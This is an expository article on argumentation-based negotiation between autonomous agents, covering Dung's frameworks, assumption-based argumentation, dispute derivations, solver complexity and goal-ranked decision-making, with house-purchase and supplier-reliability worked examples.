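# Negotiation by argument between autonomous agents, with a land lease and other business contracts as worked cases

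## Bargaining with offers and bargaining with reasons

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that make deals. One program might represent a factory that needs parts and another a supplier that sells them, and the two exchange messages until they agree on terms or give up. In most systems, the programs can only make offers and accept or reject them. A smaller line of work, which goes back to the 1980s, lets them send reasons too.

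The survey *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) defines negotiation as an interaction in which agents with conflicting interests and a desire to cooperate try to agree on how to divide scarce resources. These resources include goods, services, time and money. The definition requires both conflict and a desire to cooperate, because agents without conflicting interests only need to coordinate, and agents that don't want to cooperate have nothing to discuss.

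### The vocabulary of a deal

An agent is a program that decides and acts for someone without step-by-step instructions. For example, a shopping agent looks for a book at the best price and with the fastest delivery. The person or firm an agent negotiates for is its principal, in this case the person who wants the book. Francesca Toni, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, calls such agents "proxies for companies and people in electronic marketplaces" in *Argumentative agents for online deal-making* (2010).

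The remaining terms come from *Towards argumentation-based contract negotiation* (Dung, Thang and Toni, 2008), whose running example is the sale of a house. An offer is a proposed deal, such as house 1 for $300,000 with completion on 10 March 2008. When both sides accept an offer, they have a contract, which Dung and colleagues write as a record of the buyer, the seller, the item, and the agreed values for features such as price and completion date.

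A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept. Suppose the buyer would pay at most $450,000 and the seller would take no less than $400,000. The negotiation set contains the deals that both would prefer to no agreement or find equally good, so here it runs from $400,000 to $450,000. If the seller's minimum were $460,000, the set would be empty, and haggling could not produce a sale unless one of the limits changed.

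A deal is Pareto-optimal when no change would benefit one party without harming the other. If only the price is being negotiated, every price in the set qualifies, because each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Once the completion date is also negotiable, some deals are no longer Pareto-optimal. For example, a sale at $420,000 in June is not Pareto-optimal if the seller is moving overseas and would rather complete in March, while the buyer has no preference.

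A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by departing alone. Suppose the buyer and seller of a house each write a price in a sealed envelope, and the house is sold, at the buyer's price, only if that price is at least the seller's. Then $420,000 in both envelopes is an equilibrium, because a buyer who writes less or a seller who writes more loses the deal. But $430,000 in both is also an equilibrium, and the concept gives no way to choose between them. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, describes a more complex case with the same problem, in which computer servers bargain over which of them will store new data. Some set of stable strategies leads to any allocation that no server finds worse than walking out.

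An argument is a conclusion together with the rules and assumptions from which it is derived. For example, "This house is safe, because the council approved it" uses the rule that approved houses are safe and the assumption that nothing is wrong with this one in particular. Rahwan and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any information that may justify an agent's own stance or change another's, so they also count threats and promises as arguments.

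### Three approaches, and what offers leave out

Rahwan and colleagues sort the work on automated negotiation into three approaches. In the game-theoretic approach, researchers treat the negotiation as a game between self-interested players and look for its equilibrium. A common form is the alternating-offers model, set out by Kraus. In each period one agent proposes a deal, and the others accept it, reject it or quit. After a rejection, the turn to propose passes to another agent. The approach is precise enough that a designer can find the best strategy under given rules, and can sometimes choose rules that lead rational agents to behave as the designer wants. But most of these models assume unlimited computing power, complete knowledge of the possible outcomes and rational players, whereas a real agent may be altruistic, malicious or, in the survey's words, "simply badly-coded".

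The heuristic approach replaces the optimal strategy with rules of thumb. Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings, for example, wrote functions that an agent uses to score an incoming offer on several issues at once and to generate its next offer, which may concede on one issue to gain on another. Such agents need far less computing power, but they may miss better deals, and their designers can hardly predict what they will do without running many simulations.

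In nearly all models of either kind, agents exchange only proposals, and Rahwan and colleagues see several problems with this. The most obvious is that a refusal without a reason conveys very little information. In one of their examples, a union's agent rejects a modified pension plan because the offer doesn't include shorter working hours. Management's agent, not knowing this, responds with another pension plan and would keep doing so. A one-sentence explanation would have made those further offers unnecessary.

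The other problems concern preferences. Models built on offers usually assume that each agent can compare any two deals before bargaining starts. This is reasonable for comparing two phone companies with different charges per minute, but much less so for a union weighing a whole package of terms. The union may lack information or the time to process it, or may never have formed a view about something new to it. Preferences can also rest on false beliefs, as when a buyer bargains for one make of car because they wrongly think it is safer. The models also hold preferences fixed throughout the bargaining, although a rational agent would revise them on learning something new.

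The third approach, argumentation-based negotiation, lets agents exchange that kind of information. For example, a manager might refuse an employee's request for a large raise, then agree after the employee lists the year's achievements. Or the manager might bring working hours into a negotiation that had been about salary alone, which makes new deals possible.

This case against pure offers is somewhat too strong when applied to game theory. Kraus describes servers that reveal their private information before they bargain, under a mechanism that rewards truthful reporting. She also mentions buyers and sellers that use Bayes' rule to revise their estimates of each other's reservation price. Formal models can therefore handle an agent that is unsure of the other side's limits. They have more difficulty with an agent that is mistaken about its own interests or does not know what it could do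 with the item on offer, and arguments can add the most in these cases. Rahwan and colleagues themselves credit the argument-based approach only with a "potential ability" to overcome the limits of earlier approaches, and concede that its models are typically more complex. Finding out what the user wants also remains difficult, and *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (2017) lists it among the field's major challenges.

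### One nail, two things to hang

Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, give a small example in which giving a reason achieves what making an offer could not. Agent A wants to hang a picture and has the picture, a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver. It knows how to hang a picture with a hammer and a nail, and a mirror with a screw and a screwdriver. Agent B wants to hang a mirror and has the mirror and a nail, but it only knows how to hang a mirror with a hammer and a nail.

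Suppose first that the two could exchange only offers. A asks for the nail and B refuses. A might offer the screw and the screwdriver in return, but B knows of no use for them and would refuse again. The two refusals look the same to A, which cannot tell whether B is holding out for a better offer or needs the nail.

Parsons and colleagues instead let each message carry its grounds, and the exchange then takes three steps.

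1. A works out that it needs a nail and that B has one, and asks for it, with this reasoning attached.
2. B builds an argument for the opposite conclusion. It intends to hang a mirror; the one way it knows needs the nail; if it gives the nail away it will no longer have it; so it does not intend to give it. B sends this back as its objection.
3. A now knows what B wants the nail for. It replies that it has no mirror to hang itself, so it does not need the screw or the screwdriver and would hand them over if B asked, and that with them B can hang the mirror.

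B cannot counter the new argument, and its own earlier argument no longer holds. The earlier argument relied on a planning rule that an agent must secure the means to a goal if it knows only one way to reach it, and B now knows two. B gives up the nail and asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both agents reach their goals.

B learned what a screw is good for, and this changed the set of deals it would accept. Neither agent conceded anything in the usual sense, since both kept their goals and the objects were available from the beginning. B's objection mattered as much as A's answer, because without it A would have had no reason to think about mirrors.

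The example is deliberately simple. B believes whatever another agent tells it, under a rule that Parsons and colleagues call "Trust", so an agent that lied about screws could have obtained the nail without giving anything in return. Both agents also give away on request anything they do not intend to use, which removes the haggling over price that takes up most commercial bargaining. B does not own a hammer, so the plan it defends in step 2 would have needed A's help. Parsons and colleagues call their theories of action and planning "rather naive" and offer the example as an illustration. It shows that a reason can open a deal, but not how often this happens between parties who may mislead each other.

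### From labour disputes to business contracts

The idea began with disputes between people. Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER, from the 1980s, mediated hypothetical negotiations between unions and employers. It drew on similar past cases and on multi-attribute utility theory, a method for scoring a package of terms by how much each party values each item. When a party rejected a suggested compromise, the program either improved the compromise or produced arguments to change that party's view of it, according to Sycara's *Dispute Mediation* (1990). In *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* (1990), Sycara claimed that persuasive argumentation "lies at the heart of negotiation". Parsons and colleagues thought PERSUADER less general than their own agents because it was a third party between the two sides.

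Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, dropped the mediator and had self-interested agents argue directly with each other. They wrote a logic of the agents' beliefs, desires, goals and intentions and implemented it as a program, the Automated Negotiation Agent, which they tried out in a simulated world of blocks. They define an argument as an utterance meant to change the listener's intentions, and many of the arguments they study put pressure on the listener. In their opening example, one robot on Mars asks another to dig for a mineral. When the second robot refuses, the first may threaten to break the second's antenna or promise to help it move its equipment the next day. The second robot then has to judge how credible the speaker is and how much it needs the antenna. The picture-and-mirror deal is easy because the agents trust each other, but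 Kraus and colleagues assume that agents may be untruthful. A message therefore changes an agent's beliefs only after the agent has evaluated and accepted it.

By the time Rahwan and colleagues surveyed the field, it had logics and a few working prototypes. A European project, ARGUGRID, tried to bring agents that negotiate by argument to business contracts. Technology Networks reported that the project had a budget of €2 million and eight partners from five countries. Imperial College London coordinated it, with Toni in charge. Toni, Grammatikou and colleagues, who wrote *The ArguGRID Platform* (2008), came from Imperial, the University of Pisa, Royal Holloway, a research institute of the National Technical University of Athens and the software company InforSense. Two industrial partners, cosmoONE and GMV, supplied the test cases. cosmoONE had experience of electronic procurement, and GMV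 worked on services that use satellite images of the Earth.

The "grid" in the name is a network through which organisations share computing resources and services. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's record of the research it funds, the project associated agents with service requesters and providers. The agents decided which services would meet a user's needs and negotiated to combine them. The project's CORDIS factsheet says the aim was to support choosing suppliers and buying complex services, not to build a fully automated system. In the platform that Toni and colleagues describe, the user submits an outline of the job, an agent searches and negotiates, and the user accepts the resulting plan, rejects it or changes the outline.

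The project's agents run and meet in an environment called GOLEM. Inside each agent, an engine called MARGO compares the possible actions with the agent's ranked goals, suggests one and explains the choice. MARGO uses CaSAPI, a general tool that determines which conclusions hold when arguments conflict.

The word "argumentative" can mislead because it covers both agents that send arguments and agents that only reason with them privately. In a demonstration by Morge, in *MARGO*, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargain over a service such as an internet connection, which comes with a low or high price and a low or high warranty. The buyer opens with low price and high warranty, and the seller answers with high price and low warranty. Each then gives up one point, and they agree on high price and high warranty. The protocol allows them to send only offers, and each agent uses arguments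 privately to choose its next one. Private arguments are still useful because the principal can read them. Toni's case for ARGUGRID was partly that people could follow the reasons in words and step in if they wished.

### The order of work

Dung and colleagues use a house purchase to show how the parts fit together for one agent. The buyer first represents facts about the houses, rules that hold unless there is a reason against them, and goals numbered by importance. It gives 5 to safety, 4 to a price under $450,000, 3 to completion before 31 May 2008, and 2 each to a garden and at least three rooms. It then chooses a house using only the goals about the house itself (safety, garden and rooms), and leaves price and date for the bargaining.

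Arguing with the other side belongs between choosing a house and bargaining over it, and can continue during the bargaining. The buyer may not know whether the seller is in a rush, or whether the council really approved the building, and can ask. Dung and colleagues mark such open points in the agent's knowledge so that they can prompt questions, but do not model the questioning itself. The two sides then concede, each moving from the terms it likes best towards its reservation value. For this stage, Dung and colleagues assume that both sides know a finite set of possible deals and each other's preferences. Rahwan and colleagues criticised older approaches for very similar assumptions, so the arguments have improved the agent's choice of house, but the bargaining over its price remains fairly traditional. If the concessions meet, the agents record the house and the agreed terms as a contract.

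## Arguments built from rules and assumptions

An agent has to decide what to believe about houses or suppliers before it can choose between them, and its information often conflicts. In the house purchase, council approval is a reason to think that a building is safe, and weak foundations are a reason to think that it is not. An agent that knows of both cannot simply apply classical logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. It can instead treat the two reasons as arguments that attack each other and work out which arguments it can accept together.

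### Arguments and attacks

The usual starting point is Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Nonmonotonic reasoning is reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. The paper opens with two people whose countries are at war arguing about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that talks are impossible because the other's government does not recognise theirs (argument A). The second replies that the refusal is mutual (argument B). The first answers that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it (argument C). A and B attack each other, and C attacks B.

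An argumentation framework, in Dung's sense, consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The content of the arguments plays no further part. Three definitions follow:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks an argument in it.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if it counter-attacks every argument that attacks one of its members.
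- An admissible set is a preferred extension if no larger admissible set contains it.

In the quarrel, {A} is admissible because A attacks B back. {B} is not, because B does not attack C back. Nothing attacks C, so A and C can be accepted together, and {A, C} is the only preferred extension. The first speaker therefore wins, in line with the saying Dung set out to formalise, "The one who has the last word laughs best". If the quarrel had stopped after B, there would have been two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}, and no winner.

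Every framework has at least one preferred extension, because the empty set is always admissible. Sometimes the only preferred extension is the empty set, for example when the framework's only argument attacks itself.

Dung accepted that nobody could formally prove such definitions correct, and defended them by showing that they reproduce established theories, including the theory of games with many players. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's stable solutions to such games correspond to conflict-free sets of arguments that attack every argument outside the set.

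### From rules to arguments

Dung's framework takes the arguments as given, but a negotiating agent has to build them from facts about suppliers and from general rules. Assumption-based argumentation (ABA), which Bondarenko, Dung, Kowalski and Toni set out in 1997, provides a way to do this. Toni's *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (2014) defines an ABA framework by four components:

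- a language, which is the set of sentences the agent can use;
- rules, each with a conclusion and a list of conditions (a rule without conditions is a fact);
- assumptions, which are sentences in the language that the agent may adopt without deriving them;
- a contrary for each assumption, which is a sentence that defeats the assumption if someone derives it.

In *Argumentative agents*, Toni's examples of sentences that can serve as assumptions include uncertain beliefs ("it will rain"), beliefs without support ("some service provider is reliable") and decisions to buy a particular service. If the buyer needs only one service, the contrary of buying one is buying a different one. A contrary differs from a negation in that only assumptions have contraries and the relation can run one way, so that deriving X defeats Y but deriving Y has no effect on X.

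To build an argument, a program works backwards from a conclusion. It finds a rule with that conclusion, replaces the conclusion with the rule's conditions, and repeats this for each condition until only assumptions remain. These support the argument. One argument attacks another when its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption that supports the other. An argument that rests only on facts therefore cannot be attacked.

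An argument can be attacked only through its assumptions, so a program can compare sets of assumptions instead of sets of arguments. One set of assumptions attacks another if the contrary of some assumption in the second follows from assumptions in the first. The definitions of admissible set and preferred extension apply unchanged, and comparing sets of either kind gives matching results.

Dung and colleagues restrict their house-buying agent to flat frameworks, in which no rule concludes an assumption. The tutorial's picnic-planning example breaks this restriction. Good weather is an assumption, but a rule also derives it from the assumption that it is sunny. Anyone who assumes sun is then committed to good weather, so the definitions must also require a set of assumptions to contain every assumption that follows from it. Čyras, Fan and colleagues show in *Assumption-Based Argumentation*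 that if an assumption is also a fact, and a rule derives its contrary from it, no set is admissible, not even the empty one. Flat frameworks avoid this problem and can still express logic programming and default logic, two standard ways of reasoning with exceptions.

### A supplier that was late last year

Suppose a manufacturer's agent is considering a supplier that delivered late last year. The agent has three rules and one fact:

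```
on_time      if reliable
unreliable   if late_last_year and no_excuse
excused      if flood
late_last_year   (fact)
```

The framework has two assumptions. The contrary of `reliable` is `unreliable`, and the contrary of `no_excuse` is `excused`. Neither assumption is the conclusion of any rule, so the framework is flat.

The program works backwards from `on_time` to `reliable` and stops there, because `reliable` is an assumption. This gives an argument for `on_time` supported by {`reliable`}. It also works backwards from `unreliable` to `no_excuse` and `late_last_year`, which is a fact and needs no support. This gives an argument for `unreliable` supported by {`no_excuse`}, and this argument attacks the one for `on_time`. There is no argument for `excused`, because nothing in the framework yields `flood`.

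Suppose the agent learns that a flood closed the supplier's plant last year and adds `flood` as a fact. The argument for `excused` then needs no assumptions. The new fact changes the status of two of the four sets that can be formed from the two assumptions.

| Set of assumptions | Before the flood is known | After the flood is known |
|---|---|---|
| empty | admissible | admissible |
| {`reliable`} | not admissible, as it has no answer to `no_excuse` | preferred extension |
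| {`no_excuse`} | preferred extension | not admissible, as the facts alone yield `excused` |
| {`reliable`, `no_excuse`} | attacks itself | attacks itself |

Before the news, the preferred extension is {`no_excuse`}, from which `unreliable` follows but `on_time` does not. After the news, the preferred extension is {`reliable`}, from which `on_time` follows. The agent has withdrawn `unreliable` because it learned something new, which classical logic does not allow.

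That `on_time` fails in the first case means only that the agent has no defensible argument for punctual delivery. The agent does not conclude that the supplier will be late, because no rule leads to that conclusion.

The result also depends on what the designer wrote as a fact. Last year's record is written as a fact in this framework, so a supplier that disputes it has nothing to attack. The tutorial advises writing something as a fact only if nobody could argue against it. The designer could open the record to challenge by adding an assumption such as `record_correct` to the conditions of the second rule.

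### Two accounts of the same event

Suppose instead that the supplier reports a flood and a local newspaper denies it. The agent replaces the fact `flood` with two assumptions, `flood` and `no_flood`, each the contrary of the other. Dung and colleagues use such pairs for open questions about a house, such as whether the price is too high.

There are now two preferred extensions. In {`flood`, `reliable`}, the flood excuses the delay and `on_time` holds. In {`no_flood`, `no_excuse`}, the delay has no excuse and `on_time` does not hold. Each extension counter-attacks the other, and the logic provides no basis for choosing between them.

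A conclusion is credulously accepted if it holds in at least one preferred extension, and sceptically accepted if it holds in all of them. Here `on_time` is only credulously accepted, while `late_last_year` is accepted in both senses. A buyer whose production line would stop without the parts should want sceptical acceptance, and the house-buying agent applies the same standard when it ranks houses by their goals.

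Toni, in *Assumption-based argumentation for selection and composition of services*, considers an investor choosing a country for a business. One source reports that a country has signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and another reports that it has not. Toni attaches to each rule the assumption that the rule applies in this case, and makes the opposite of the rule's conclusion the contrary of that assumption. Each report then prevails in some preferred extension.

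An agent can accept a claim sceptically without knowing which account is true. Suppose the rival explanations for the delay are a flood and a strike, and either would excuse it. Then `reliable` belongs to both preferred extensions, so `on_time` is sceptically accepted. The grounded extension is a more cautious standard. It starts with the assumptions that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adds those that the current set defends until there are none left to add. Here something attacks every assumption, so the grounded extension is empty and `on_time` is not accepted. The tutorial gives an abstract example with the same structure and remarks that the grounded semantics "takes no chances at all". A designer has to pick a standard in advance, and in a case like this the choice determines whether the supplier gets the order.

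### How a program finds the answer

A framework with two assumptions has four sets to check, but one with thirty has more than a billion. The early ABA programs avoid listing them by staging a dispute, a method from Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2005), in *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation*. One program plays both a proponent, who defends a conclusion, and an opponent, who attacks it. With the flood as a fact, the dispute over `on_time` has four steps:

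1. The proponent has to establish `on_time`. The only rule for it requires `reliable`, so the proponent adopts that assumption.
2. The opponent attacks `reliable` by deriving `unreliable`. This rests on a fact, `late_last_year`, and an assumption, `no_excuse`.
3. The proponent picks `no_excuse` as the weak point and tries to derive its contrary, `excused`.
4. The rule for `excused` requires `flood`, which is a fact. The opponent has nothing left to attack, and the proponent wins.

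Without the flood, the proponent gets stuck at step 4 and the dispute fails. When a dispute succeeds, the program returns the assumptions the proponent relied on, here {`reliable`}, and the tree of arguments on both sides, which the principal can read as an explanation. The proponent can never rely on an assumption it has also attacked, so the returned set cannot attack itself.

Rival accounts also require a rule for repeated assumptions. If the proponent relies on the assumption `flood` and the opponent replies with `no_flood`, the proponent can only answer with `flood` again. The procedure for admissible sets accepts this repetition because `flood` is already part of the defence. The procedure for the grounded extension rejects it, so `on_time` fails there.

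Dispute derivations build only the arguments that bear on the question. The tutorial reports that any set they return is admissible. For a large class of frameworks, roughly those whose rules are not circular, they can also find a defence whenever one exists. CaSAPI, the tool inside the ARGUGRID agents, and its successors proxdd and grapharg implement dispute derivations in the programming language Prolog. But *Flexible Dispute Derivations* (2021) notes that the method serves primarily to decide credulous acceptance. A buyer that wants to know whether `on_time` holds in every preferred extension needs an additional method.

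Lehtonen, Wallner and Järvisalo (2021), in *Declarative Algorithms and Complexity Results for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, bring together the known results for flat frameworks with explicitly listed rules. Checking whether a given set is admissible is quick. The program sets aside every assumption that the set attacks, then tests whether the remaining assumptions can attack the set. Finding a suitable set is harder, because credulous acceptance under preferred extensions is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

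Sceptical acceptance is one complexity level harder (Π₂ᵖ-complete). To show that a conclusion is not sceptically accepted, a program must find a preferred extension in which it fails, and to confirm that a set is preferred, the program must rule out every larger admissible set that contains it. The grounded extension is more cautious, but it can be computed in polynomial time, so it remains practical for large frameworks.

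These are worst cases, and a single purchase may fall far below them. The house buyer's framework has eleven assumptions and therefore 2,048 sets of them, few enough for a computer to check every one.

For larger problems, Lehtonen and colleagues translate the framework into answer set programming, in which a general-purpose solver searches for the sets that satisfy a list of logical rules. Their system, ASPforABA, came first in all six ABA contests at the 2025 International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA), whose final results were announced in February 2026 (Wallner 2026, *ICCMA 2025*). Each solver had 1,200 seconds for each of 320 frameworks, and a failure counted as 2,400 seconds (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner 2025, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). On sceptical acceptance under preferred extensions, ASPforABA averaged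 344 seconds and the best version of the runner-up, 100BA, averaged 499 (ICCMA, *Results and Data*).

Other solvers solved some frameworks that ASPforABA could not. The difficulty was also largely deliberate, since researchers had built 120 of the test frameworks to be hard. Another 120, from a generator modelled on a real application, were computationally simple for the competition's tasks.

Newer work tries to avoid translations that take a lot of computation. An older method turns an ABA framework into a graph of arguments like Dung's, but *Splitting Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) points out that the graph can be exponentially larger than the framework, and instead computes the extensions piece by piece. Lagniez, Lonca and Mailly (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Assumption-based Argumentation*, give a general logic solver an incomplete version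 of the problem and add the missing constraints as they discover them. They report that this beats the best existing solvers on some classes of problem. *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) studies non-flat frameworks, for which no programs existed when Toni wrote the tutorial.

### Where the rules and the odds come from

No solver can check whether the rules are true. If the designer of the supplier example forgets the rule that a flood excuses a delay, `on_time` fails even when the agent knows about the flood, and the output doesn't show that a rule is missing. The tutorial calls this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Programs can sometimes extract a framework from existing data, such as tables of clinical trials. Otherwise people have to write it by hand, and several versions may fit the same problem. The tutorial recommends testing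 them as software engineers test code.

In the house purchase example, Dung and colleagues take the features of each house directly from information about the property, whereas general beliefs, such as those about what makes a house safe, "need to be 'programmed' into the agent". Language models can now draft such rules from text, but someone still has to check them.

Prices and dates add another difficulty. In ordinary ABA, a rule with a variable is shorthand for a separate rule for every value the variable can take, which could be a very long list for prices. *Constrained Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) extends ABA to rules that contain variables and constraints on them.

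Plain ABA also does not represent probabilities. Hunter (2017) observes in lecture slides that abstract argumentation treats all arguments as equal, although real ones differ in strength. The agent with two accounts of the flood has the same two preferred extensions whether the flood is almost certain or very unlikely. A weak counter-argument works as well as a strong one. In the tutorial's opening example, someone out walking considers taking a piece of lasagna from a friend but worries about having no fork. The thought "I may have a fork after all" is enough to defend taking it.

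In decision theory, this is the case of strict uncertainty, in which several outcomes are possible and their probabilities are unknown. Plain ABA suits a buyer dealing with a supplier for the first time. Researchers have proposed several extensions for buyers with better information. Hunter describes one that assigns probabilities to different versions of the argument graph. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) adds numerical weights, and *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) replaces in-or-out acceptance with degrees of acceptance. These numbers also need a source. A buyer with records of a supplier's last hundred deliveries can use them in plain ABA only through a rule with a cut-off, such as one that concludes `unreliable` after ten late deliveries, and the logic doesn't determine what the cut-off should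 be.

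## Choosing between options by ranked goals

An agent that knows which conclusions it can defend still has to choose a house or a supplier. For the house purchase, Dung and colleagues number the buyer's goals by importance and write the buyer's beliefs as a flat ABA framework, with the options as assumptions.

The assumptions `house1` and `house2` are each other's contraries, so no admissible set contains both. To evaluate house 1, the agent finds the preferred extensions that contain `house1` and checks which goals follow in each.

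The buyer in the example knows little about either house. It believes that house 1 has five rooms, that house 2 costs $400,000 and that the seller of house 2 is moving overseas. It cannot infer from its rules that either house has a garden or a building certificate. House 1 therefore meets one structural goal, having at least three rooms, provided the designer adds the rule that five rooms are at least three. House 2 meets none, so the buyer should negotiate over house 1. The choice is harder when each house meets goals that the other does not.

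### Comparing two sets of goals

A choice's goal state, or state for short, is the set of goals that the choice satisfies. Write P(g) for the number attached to goal g. An agent prefers state s to state s′ if two conditions hold:

1. some goal g is in s but not in s′;
2. every goal g′ in s′ with P(g′) ≥ P(g) is also in s.

Dung and colleagues illustrate this with three goals, where P(g0) = P(g1) = 2 and P(g2) = 1, and three states: s1 = {g0, g1}, s2 = {g0, g2} and s3 = {g1, g2}.

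- The agent prefers s1 to s2. Take g = g1, which s2 lacks. The only goal in s2 with a rank of at least 2 is g0, and s1 contains it.
- The agent does not prefer s2 to s1. The only goal that s2 has and s1 lacks is g2, and s1 contains g1, which ranks higher than g2 and is missing from s2.
- The agent prefers s1 to s3 for the same reason, with g0 and g1 exchanged.
- The agent has no preference between s2 and s3. Only s2 contains g0 and only s3 contains g1, and since both goals have rank 2, each blocks the other.

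An agent can compare two states at the highest rank where their goals differ. It prefers the state that contains all of the other's goals at that rank and at least one more, regardless of goals at lower ranks. If each state contains a goal at that rank that the other lacks, the agent prefers neither.

Dung and colleagues describe s2 and s3 as "incomparable and thus equally preferred", but incomparable states need not be equally preferred. A fourth state, {g1}, is also incomparable with s2, because g0 and g1 block each other again. If incomparable states were equally preferred, s3 and {g1} would both be as good as s2 and therefore as good as each other. Yet the agent prefers s3, which has g1 and g2, to {g1} alone. The ordering leaves some pairs of houses unranked. Because bargaining requires a complete ranking, Dung and colleagues let each agent use any complete ranking that agrees with the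 partial one, so the designer or the principal has to decide how to rank those pairs.

In *Argumentative agents*, Toni adds that a state counts as preferred to itself, which makes the relation a partial order in the usual sense. If all goals have the same rank, the ordering reduces to set inclusion, so one option is better than another only if it meets all the same goals and at least one more.

### A possible airport

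The agent often cannot tell which goals an option will meet. In the paper's example, the buyer wants a quiet neighbourhood, and one house stands where the government may build an airport. There are strong arguments for and against the airport, so the framework contains both `airport` and its opposite as assumptions. A second house has no council approval and may be unsafe. Each house has several possible states, so the agent must compare two sets of states.

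Dung and colleagues give no numbers for this case. Suppose the buyer still ranks safety 5, a garden 2 and three rooms 2, and also ranks quiet 3. Suppose the houses meet the following goals.

| House | If things turn out well | If things turn out badly | Goals met in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the possible airport | safe, quiet | safe | safe |
| Without council approval | safe, quiet, garden, rooms | quiet, garden, rooms | quiet, garden, rooms |

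The last column gives the min-state, which contains exactly the goals that hold in every possible state. One option is minmax-preferred to another if the agent prefers the first option's min-state to the second's. Here the highest-ranked goal on which the min-states differ is safety, at rank 5, so the agent chooses the house near the possible airport. The other house's garden, rooms and quiet do not change the choice because those goals rank lower.

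The alternative is sceptical preference. For each option, the agent collects the goals that hold in every preferred extension containing that option, and compares the resulting sets with the same ordering. Dung and colleagues state that the two methods always agree. Whether they do depends on how a state is defined, and the paper's formal definition does not work.

That definition makes a structural state a "maximal consistent set" of goals, where a set is inconsistent if it contains a goal and its negation. The buyer's structural goals are safety, a garden and at least three rooms. None of them negates another, so the only maximal consistent set contains all three. A house without a garden would have no state, and the min-state is defined only for a non-empty set of states. A footnote in the paper contradicts the definition by counting any set of goals as a state in a language without negation.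 The example with ranks 2, 2 and 1 also depends on states that leave out a goal.

Toni's restatement drops the requirement that the set be maximal and treats a state as a set of goals. Read literally, it makes every min-state empty, because each option gets every state that some preferred extension satisfies, and an extension that satisfies {safe, quiet} also satisfies {safe} and the empty set. But Toni also explains that the different states correspond to different ways of filling in missing information and resolving conflicts. On that reading, each preferred extension produces one state, which contains all the goals that hold in that extension.

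With this definition, the proof is short. A goal is in an option's min-state if it is in all of the option's states. There is one state for each preferred extension containing the option, so the goal must hold in all of those extensions, which is also the condition for being in the sceptical state. The two sets are therefore identical for every option, and comparing options by either set with the same ordering gives the same result.

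Because of this equivalence, the agent can take one goal at a time and test whether it is sceptically accepted given a particular house, without having to list that house's possible states.

### An option that is better in every case and still loses

Toni describes the comparison of min-states as the standard minimax criterion from decision theory, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced. Under that criterion, an agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The min-state matches the worst outcome when one of the possible states is contained in all the others, as in the airport table. Otherwise, the min-state may describe a situation that cannot occur.

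Suppose the buyer ranks a fast rail link 2, quiet 2 and a garden 1. The house near the airport site gets the rail link if the government builds the airport and has quiet if it does not. A house on a main road has only a garden. The house near the site is better than the one on the main road in both cases, because a rail link and quiet each outrank a garden. But it satisfies no single goal in both cases, so its min-state is empty. The other house's min-state contains the garden, so the agent chooses the house on the main road.

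Wald's criterion would not lead to this mistake, because both possible outcomes of the house near the site are better than a garden. A designer who notices the mistake can correct it by adding a goal of rank 2, "good location", with one rule that derives it from a rail link and another that derives it from quiet. The new goal holds in both cases and therefore enters the min-state.

Morge points out that the sceptical standard suits a risk-averse agent, while a risk-taking agent may be satisfied with goals that an option can possibly reach. By this credulous standard, the house without council approval would be the best option in the table, since it may meet all four goals.

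### Other ways to argue for an option

The simplest alternative uses neither ranks nor uncertainty. In *Dominant decisions by argumentation agents*, Matt, Toni and Vaccari call an option dominant if it provides every benefit that any other option provides. In their example, a guest wants lodging that is near Imperial College London and cheap, meaning at most $50 a night. A student hall at $50 meets both goals, a nearby hotel at $70 is only near, and the Ritz, further away at $200, meets neither, so the hall is dominant.

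Arguments in this system attack an option by comparing it with another. One argument against the hotel, for example, is that the hall is cheap and, as far as anyone can show, the hotel is not. The hotel's only defence is a proof that it is cheap too. Matt and colleagues prove that an option forms an admissible set by itself exactly when it is dominant. A dominant option has every benefit that can be cited in an attack, so the assumption behind each attack can be refuted. If an option is not dominant, some other option has a benefit it lacks, and it has no defence against the attack based on that benefit.

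Often no option is dominant, so Matt and colleagues also score each option by the share of attacks it can answer. In a variant of the example, anything up to $70 counts as cheap and the hotel is also luxurious. The hotel answers every attack and scores 1, while the hall answers two of three and scores 2/3. The attacks can also be weighted. With weights of 2 for cheap, 3 for near and 1 for luxury, the formula gives the hotel 1 and the hall 5/6. Matt and colleagues print the two weighted scores the wrong way round.

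Weights let several small benefits outweigh a large one, which ranks do not allow. But an option that meets some goals can still score no higher than one that meets none, because an option can be defended against an attack only if it offers the benefit the attack is based on. Suppose one house offers only safety and its sole rival offers only a garden and three rooms. Neither can be defended against the other's attacks, so both score 0 whatever the weights.

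*Using Arguments for Making Decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2004) keeps the ranks and adds degrees of certainty to the agent's knowledge. It distinguishes a pessimistic attitude from an optimistic one. An optimistic agent assumes that it will reach a goal unless it can prove otherwise, looks for arguments that a decision would defeat a goal, and prefers the decision with the weakest such arguments against it. The standard example is whether to take an umbrella. The answer depends on how certain the rain is, and the optimistic agent leaves the umbrella at home if the certainty is below a threshold, which the house buyer's method lacks.

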